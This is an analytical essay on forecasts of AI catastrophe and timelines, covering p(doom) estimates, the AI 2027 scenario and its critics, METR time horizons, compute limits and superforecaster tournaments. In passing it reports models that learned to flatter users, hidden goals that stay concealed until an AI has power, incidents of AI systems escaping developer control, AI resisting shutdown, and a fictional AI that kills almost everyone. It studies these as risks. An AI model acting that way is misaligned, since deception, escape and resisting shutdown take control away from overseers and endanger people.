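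The commenters also argued about whether anyone could justify a 99% probability of catastrophe. Harms guessed that this was roughly Yudkowsky's estimate if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky avoids giving figures. One commenter thought that years of failing to find a workable alignment proposal couldn't support so much certainty. Another replied that 99% isn't especially high and that people are surer than that of many things. The first answered that several well-informed people, such as Paul Christiano, disagree with this forecast, which is rarely true of the things people are that sure of.

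That answer is persuasive, and it also applies to low estimates. If someone whose estimate is 99% allows a 10% chance that a critic who says 20% is right, their estimate falls to 91%. If someone whose estimate is 2.6% allows a 10% chance that a critic who says 90% is right, their estimate rises to 11%. Adelstein acknowledged in his review that doubts of this kind push a low estimate up. A forecaster can defend either extreme only by arguing that the other side's view deserves very little weight.

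### Whether ordinary training makes AI safe

Harms considered the disagreement over the second of Adelstein's stages the hardest to resolve. Adelstein thought that developers who reward good behaviour in enough situations will probably get an AI that behaves well, and he pointed to the friendliness of existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such arguments with the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks rather than red barns, and nobody can tell which until it has the power to pursue them in other ways.

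Harms listed models that had been hostile or had flattered users, including one that learned to flatter because its developers trained it on human approval. He added that if slaveholders had used RLHF, their AI would have learned to defend slavery. Adelstein conceded to him privately that current models were better described as lacking any drive to act independently than as nice. That weakens the support for the 70%, because systems that rarely pursue their own goals are poor evidence of how systems that do would behave.

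But Harms then set a very high standard, asking whether Anthropic's model Claude had the correct view of population ethics. A commenter pointed out that an AI can avoid killing everyone without having solved moral philosophy. It needs to act well enough in the role people give it and avoid irreversible mistakes. Much of the dispute about the 70% figure is over which of these standards "aligned" refers to, which is the sort of problem Sempere had in mind.

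Adelstein defended his estimate again in February 2026 on the Doom Debates podcast, in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. The host, Liron Shapira, who put the risk at 50%, raised the multiple-stage fallacy early on. He argued that companies are building powerful engines for achieving goals and wrapping them in friendly personalities, and that someone could remove the wrapper or copy the engine. Adelstein maintained that the success of current training is evidence that later systems will stay compliant. Shapira wasn't convinced, though they agreed that a global pause might prove necessary.

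### An eleven-stage estimate revised in 2026

Shapira had earlier listed eleven claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that alignment is solvable, any one of which would be a reason not to expect catastrophe. Liam Robins used the list in June 2025 to calculate a risk of 3.38%, and Shapira interviewed him about the list in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. In 2026 Robins published a new figure in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*.

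The eleven stages themselves had given 37.5% in 2025, and gave 42.2% in 2026. An average chance of about 92% that each reason for hope fails is enough for that. The low figure of 2025 came from what Robins did next, which was to shrink the result more than tenfold for reasons outside the model, including the failure of past predictions of doom. Robins later decided that this was a mistake and instead gave 60% weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% by 2050:

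0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had applied this formula to the old stages, the estimate would have been 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points of increase came from the change in method, and only two from a year of news about AI. Robins admitted that the 60% weight on superforecasters was largely arbitrary. At 80%, their weight the year before, the new estimate would be 9.1%.

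Robins did become more hopeful about one stage that Adelstein also uses, that people would detect and stop a misaligned AGI in time. In several incidents over the year, AI systems had escaped their developers' control without causing a catastrophe, and companies and governments had paid attention. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help deliberately slow progress. Robins took this as evidence that dangers will appear gradually, but still put the chance of stopping a misaligned AGI in time at only 30%.

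The incidents support the first part of Adelstein's fourth stage, the claim that smaller failures will come before a disaster. The second part is that such failures will lead to a shutdown, and none has yet led to the kind he had in mind. He told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough to cause one. Replacing his 60% with Robins's 30% raises Adelstein's estimate to 4.5%.

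## AI 2027 and the doubts raised against fast progress

Adelstein, Soares and Robins all argued from lists of things that have to go right or wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) instead presents a single month-by-month story of how superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2027. Readers can then judge whether the story is plausible.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027. China steals one of its models and the two countries race. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research and within the year become far more capable than any human. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

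### The whole story and the main claim

The introduction to AI 2027 says it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, which is a much weaker claim than the story makes. Many other stories would also fit that claim, including ones with no theft, no race and a different leading company.

Suppose the story has twenty important details, each 70% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.08%. A reader could accept that figure and still give superintelligence by 2030 a probability of 30%, because almost all of the 30% would come from futures that nobody has written down. Multiplying the probabilities is correct for the whole story, which requires every detail, but it would be a mistake to present 0.08% as the probability of the main claim.

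Some details of AI 2027 matter much more to its main claim than others. If China never steals a model, the story is false, but superintelligence is about as likely as before. If AI systems turn out to be no help with AI research, the main claim loses most of its support. A critic therefore needs to ask how much less likely the main claim would be if a particular detail were wrong.

Detail makes a story persuasive because each event gives a reason for the next, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. A detailed story can also remind readers of a route they had overlooked, but one route with a probability of 0.08% should change their forecasts very little unless it points to a family of similar routes. Here, that family is the routes in which AI speeds up AI research.

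Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's five authors, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were useful even when a particular one was unlikely. They based its dates roughly on the median forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, held when they began writing. By the time they published it, none of them had 2027 as their median year.

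### How the timelines model worked

A forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario used two methods to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply.

One method extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The forecasters estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly the horizon would grow, which together gave a date. The other method started from the predicted date when AI would match strong human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large bodies of code or working without quick feedback. In both methods, the forecasters assumed AI would speed up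 research along the way, and they ran many simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of dates.

The gaps resemble stages, but each one adds months to a date instead of lowering a probability through multiplication. Six gaps of six months each delay the result by three years but never make it impossible. Adding delays suits obstacles that people expect to overcome eventually, such as a shortage of chips, better than conditions that must all hold by a deadline. But it can go wrong in ways similar to multiplying probabilities. Forgetting a gap makes the date too early, and adding two gaps that companies can close at the same time makes it too late.

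### titotal's critique and the reply

The main published criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist. It concentrates on the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before instead of the same amount of time.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon fifteen doublings above today's. With constant doublings it arrives in 60 months, and with shrinking ones in 32. Now suppose today's horizon is really a thousand times shorter, so that it needs 25 doublings. Constant doublings then take 100 months, but shrinking ones take only 37. With shrinking doublings, a thousandfold error in the starting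 point moves the date by only about five months, so the answer depends largely on the assumed curve rather than the data.

titotal also argued that the supposedly exponential version wasn't exponential, because of the speed-ups added to it, that the model left out important variables, and that the forecasters' graphs were unjustified. Lifland had read the critique for errors before it appeared. He had already released a revised model on 8 June 2025, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

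The forecasters' best argument for the faster curve is that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it gives little basis for estimating when that will start or for assuming that each doubling will take 10% less time. The forecasters also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it showed their reasoning and gave others something to improve.

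Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded much of the point about horizons, writing in the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different dates.

titotal's critique is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's terms, because it gives no reason to expect a late date. titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on such models, and one reader asked in reply what better model they should use.

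### Four limits on the size of training runs

Other doubts concern whether AI companies can keep increasing the computation they use to train their systems. These increases are partly responsible for the systems' improvement, but they require electricity, chips and data. In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. It measured training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵.

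| Limit | What sets it | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity supply for data centres | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | Factories' capacity to make and package AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | Supply of text, images and other material | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | Delays as signals pass through and between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

The largest possible run is the smallest number in the last column, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The other three limits don't reduce it further. For example, a company with enough chips for 9 × 10²⁹ operations but only enough electricity for 2 × 10²⁹ couldn't use all its chips.

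Suppose a company wants a run of 10³¹ operations. Its power supply allows 2% of that, its chips 9%, its data 20% and latency 100%. The largest possible run is 2% of the target, because power is the tightest limit. Doubling the supply of power would double that run, while doubling the supply of data would change nothing. A sceptic who treats each limit as a separate discount multiplies the four percentages and gets 0.036%, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, which is about 1/56 of the correct figure.

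Each limit is uncertain, so the forecast still involves probabilities. A forecaster might give power a 60% chance of allowing a run of a certain size, chips 90%, data 85% and latency 99%. The run needs all four, so its chance is at most 60%, and about 45% if the limits are independent. The tightest limit lowers that chance the most, and each limit that is very unlikely to bind lowers it very little, however many such limits a sceptic adds.

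By late 2026 none of Epoch's four limits had been properly tested. Computation for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and a trend that reaches 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations in 2030 passes through only about 10²⁷ in 2026. That is roughly 250 times below the tightest limit, so we would expect continued progress even if Epoch's figures are exactly right.

On power, Epoch had expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and in July 2025 Meta announced one that could grow to 5, though the announcement doesn't show that the power will be available. On chips, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, still expected growth in training computation to slow. On data, developers now lack ways to check a model's work as well as text to train it on, because much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises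 tasks and a program checks its answers. Latency should matter only for training runs far larger than today's.

Progress can also continue despite a limit on the largest run, because better algorithms get more from the same computation. They can therefore make up for a shortage of power, much as Christiano argued about the steps in the 0.4% forecast. One doubt about algorithms is that the recent gains are temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company that spends 1% of its computation budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold within the same budget, but once the share reaches 50%, the spending can hardly grow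 faster than the budget does.

METR's figures don't yet show this slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase each year.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Poor performance on long tasks would usually result from problems with power or algorithms, so a sceptic who lists it as a separate obstacle counts some of the same doubt twice. Whether METR's measurements describe real work is a separate question.

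METR gives a model several attempts at each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With β at 0.6, close to what METR's figures imply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a tenth as long as h. A model with a twelve-hour horizon would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of a little over an hour.

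The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project.

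Exact time horizons are very uncertain. In early 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about twelve hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an analyst changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR also had few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and that the lengths of the others were estimated.

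Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

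METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't, however, rule out bias from METR's testers being stronger on the harder tasks. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

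### Extrapolating the trend

In November, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 6.2 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it gets there in about September 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, it gets there in the middle of 2030. If the true horizon is half of what METR measured, the first date is only 3.6 months later. That delay stays the same however long the target horizon is, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling.

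This forecast has no stages, so the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't apply to it. Nobody has to list the inventions AI companies will need or guess the chance of each. The slope already includes the effect of every obstacle that researchers overcame while METR was measuring, including those no sceptic thought of.

Extrapolating the trend leaves out obstacles that haven't begun to matter. A power limit that first binds in 2029 has no effect on data from 2026, so it doesn't show up in a graph of time horizons. The trend will also continue only if investment keeps growing and governments don't intervene. A forecaster who extrapolates assumes that all these conditions will hold, usually without writing them down, so the defeaters still exist but aren't assigned probabilities.

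The measure can also stop tracking what people care about. METR's November tests included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that the acceleration might not be as general in other areas.

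Tests on ordinary work have given less impressive results too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons based on METR's figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

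If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, it reaches any given level only about 18 months later at the present rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work is on a slower trend and that the delay gets longer the further ahead one looks. However, Naam's comparison of OpenAI's figures covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a time to establish a separate trend.

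Even short extrapolations are hard to judge. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of the brain's computing speed appeared in the 0.4% forecast, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After METR estimated a twelve-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, Cotra called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original prediction. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show whether the prediction or the retraction was more accurate.

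### How the forecasts moved

The scenario's details had an advantage over a bare date because its authors could check them. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Most qualitative predictions were on pace, but measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted speed. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. A year of the story takes about 18 months at the first speed and 16 at the second.

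The 65% depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the original grading, though the graders considered this a worse indicator. They were also grading their own predictions. More importantly, the 2025 predictions cover the calm period before AI takes over AI research, and critics doubt that takeover most.

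The forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | What they forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

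The rows cover different milestones, so they aren't a single series. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher has to replace the researchers too.

The forecasters also changed their methods, and in August began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling it three times makes them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. In November Lifland and colleagues presented several simple extrapolations and a version of their full model. Most of the simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027, but the one based on the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028.

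The full model had given METR's estimate of the current acceleration a very low probability, so the forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched the estimate. The median date in these histories was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to account for a surprise, but it relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that has just failed a test. When the forecasters also required the histories to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the median date moved later.

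The rough agreement between several methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's report or on other figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress was unusual for a few months, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how likely such an error is.

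The report also addresses some of the stacked doubts directly. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted its finding that METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But this finding covers one company in autumn 2026, before limits like Epoch's would have appeared.

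Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but thought people were reading too much into them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli suggested that companies may have had much more computation for experiments. If so, part of the acceleration came from extra chips rather than from AI doing research, and that part would fade when the supply of chips grew more slowly.

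Tadepalli's other objection concerns a step that the forecast leaves implicit. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 75% chance and this stronger result 50% assumes a 67% chance that the first will lead to the second by the end of that year. People with longer timelines usually doubt that step, because AI may need data from fields where answers are slow or hard to check. METR's report has no evidence on this step. A reader who halves the 67% gets an overall forecast of 25% without disputing anything METR found.

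### What would settle the dispute

Power, chips, data, algorithms and long tasks had not stopped fast progress by late 2026. The sceptics' doubts about these five have failed so far, but this is closer to one failed prediction than five, because the same investment pays for power stations, chips and researchers. Doubts about them therefore tend to fail together while the money lasts, and could all come true together if it stopped.

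If the November forecast has not come true by the end of 2027, that would count against it but would not by itself show which doubt was right. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, the November forecast would be wrong, but the claim in the scenario's introduction would still be fulfilled. A long deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested.

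## Superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI 2027 forecasts came from one small team. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger and more divided group about the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

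The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

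These are the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

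In 2022 the organisers could not reward participants for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded them for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants who did better at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only five such experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small social group, and that they scored better because they were better at predicting one another. Nobody has shown that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events decades away.

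Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since their long-range forecasts were unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

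### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when advanced AI would arrive, and their answers depended heavily on the question. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human. They gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists. But in a survey after the tournament, transformative AI was defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year, and their median probability of that happening by 2100 was only 3%. This definition is much more specific than change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

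Forecasts from some of the tournament's other questions can be used in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model to calculate a date for transformative AI indirectly. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, based on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Her estimate was a wide range of amounts, each with a probability. She then forecast when a developer could afford each amount, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

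Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's range for the computation needed and replaced her other inputs with the superforecasters' medians:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
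| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Because small differences in these rates compound, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper over 25 years at Cotra's rate but only about 70 times cheaper at the superforecasters' rate. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that a developer could afford the necessary computation is about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs give 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

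With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model therefore gives about 60% by 2100, while their direct answer was 3%. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the multiple-stage fallacy, because splitting up the question made the answer much higher. But Cotra's model combines quantities and growth rates to get a date, rather than multiplying the probabilities of a series of conditions, so adding another input doesn't automatically lower the result.

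### Can 60% and 3% both be right?

The two figures describe different events, so a forecaster can accept both without contradiction. The 60% is the chance that enough computation will be affordable, given Cotra's assumptions about how much is enough. The superforecasters never forecast that amount, and Hadshar thinks they would probably reject some of the model's assumptions. A forecaster who accepts both figures and thinks growth above 15% requires that computation must give such growth at most a 5% chance if the computation becomes affordable.

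Moderate doubts are enough to produce a drop this large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that Cotra's range is roughly right, a 50% chance that developers would then build transformative AI, and a 25% chance that it would raise growth above 15%. If all three are necessary, the 60% falls to 3%. This makes the answers consistent, but nobody asked the superforecasters for these three probabilities.

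Much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions. The survey also included a question on AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance, compared with 3.8% for growth above 15% by the same date. The model's estimate for 2070 is 35%, about nine times the superforecasters' growth figure. The change of definition accounts for a factor of 3.4, which leaves a factor of 2.7 to explain.

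Uncertainty about the inputs can't explain the gap, because even the most conservative values that Hadshar tried give 31% by 2100, ten times the direct answer. Cotra's warnings about her model don't explain it either. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when other requirements would still be missing, but to understate it in the long run, when researchers would probably have found a different route.

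The superforecasters gave inconsistent answers about growth above 15%. Their median probability was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Some of them must have given the later date a lower probability than the earlier one, because otherwise the median could not have fallen. The experts' median fell further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100. Participants answered these questions without the tournament's discussion and rewards, which may be why nobody caught the mistake.

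The superforecasters' spending figures also look too low. They imply that the most expensive training run of 2050 will cost about $300 million. But at the chip prices assumed in the 0.4% forecast, a run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly what the trend implies for 2026, would cost about $700 million. Spending was the largest source of the difference from Cotra's results, so correcting the figures would move the 60% closer to her 78% and further from the direct answer.

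### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

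The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants said the project's arguments did not cause their changes. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The organisers had hoped to bring the two groups together by having participants look for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 5%. The sceptics said that such a finding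 would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn very little from the answer.

The groups agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics put the chance at 90%, and the concerned group at 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

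A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would reach about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' 0.12% is far lower, so they must expect most of the danger to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. One commenter pointed out that the concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction, which was Soares's argument too. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned group's case. Another commenter suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, so their arguments will naturally be longer. A third replied that long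 arguments about the future are still usually wrong, however good the reason for making them.

### How conditional trees measure the value of a question

For *Conditional Trees*, a related project to find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, often by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. Assuming that event had happened, they named a second, later one, and then usually a third. The answers form a tree that shows how the estimated risk changes along each branch.

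The researchers turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers choose a smaller set, and then about 20 minutes on each of those. For every question c, they estimated how likely it was to come true and how likely extinction would be if it did. The value of a question is the average amount by which its answer would change the forecast:

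Value = P(c) × D(yes) + P(not c) × D(no)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D(yes) compares the forecast before the answer with the forecast after a yes, and D(no) does the same for a no. The researchers divided the result by the value of learning for certain whether AI causes extinction. For example, a yes to the question about self-copying AI would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they think a yes has only a 1% chance. A no would lower their estimate to about 0.091%. The question is therefore worth about 1.8% of the maximum value.

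The most valuable question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would block many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

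That comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same eight people had helped screen the interview questions, while the researchers chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. With so few people, one strong opinion can also decide a ranking. The quick screening wasn't very reliable either, since it initially eliminated the question that later came first.

A question can be informative without bringing forecasters closer to agreement. If AI systems blocked many people from voting or using their money, the superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise about 13-fold, from 0.25% to 3.4%, and the experts' would nearly double, from 16.8% to about 32%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would shrink from 67 to about 10, but the gap would grow from 17 to 29 percentage points.

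The study also shows how forecasters can handle related defeaters without assuming they are independent. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters to judge all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. This accounts for any overlap between the questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question, so ten defeaters would require 1,024.

### What the forecasters missed about AI by 2025

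By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI performance: two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, called MATH and MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

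| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four surprises had a common cause, since language models that do better than expected on one of these tests will probably do better than expected on the others too. The evidence is therefore closer to a single surprise that favours the experts by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

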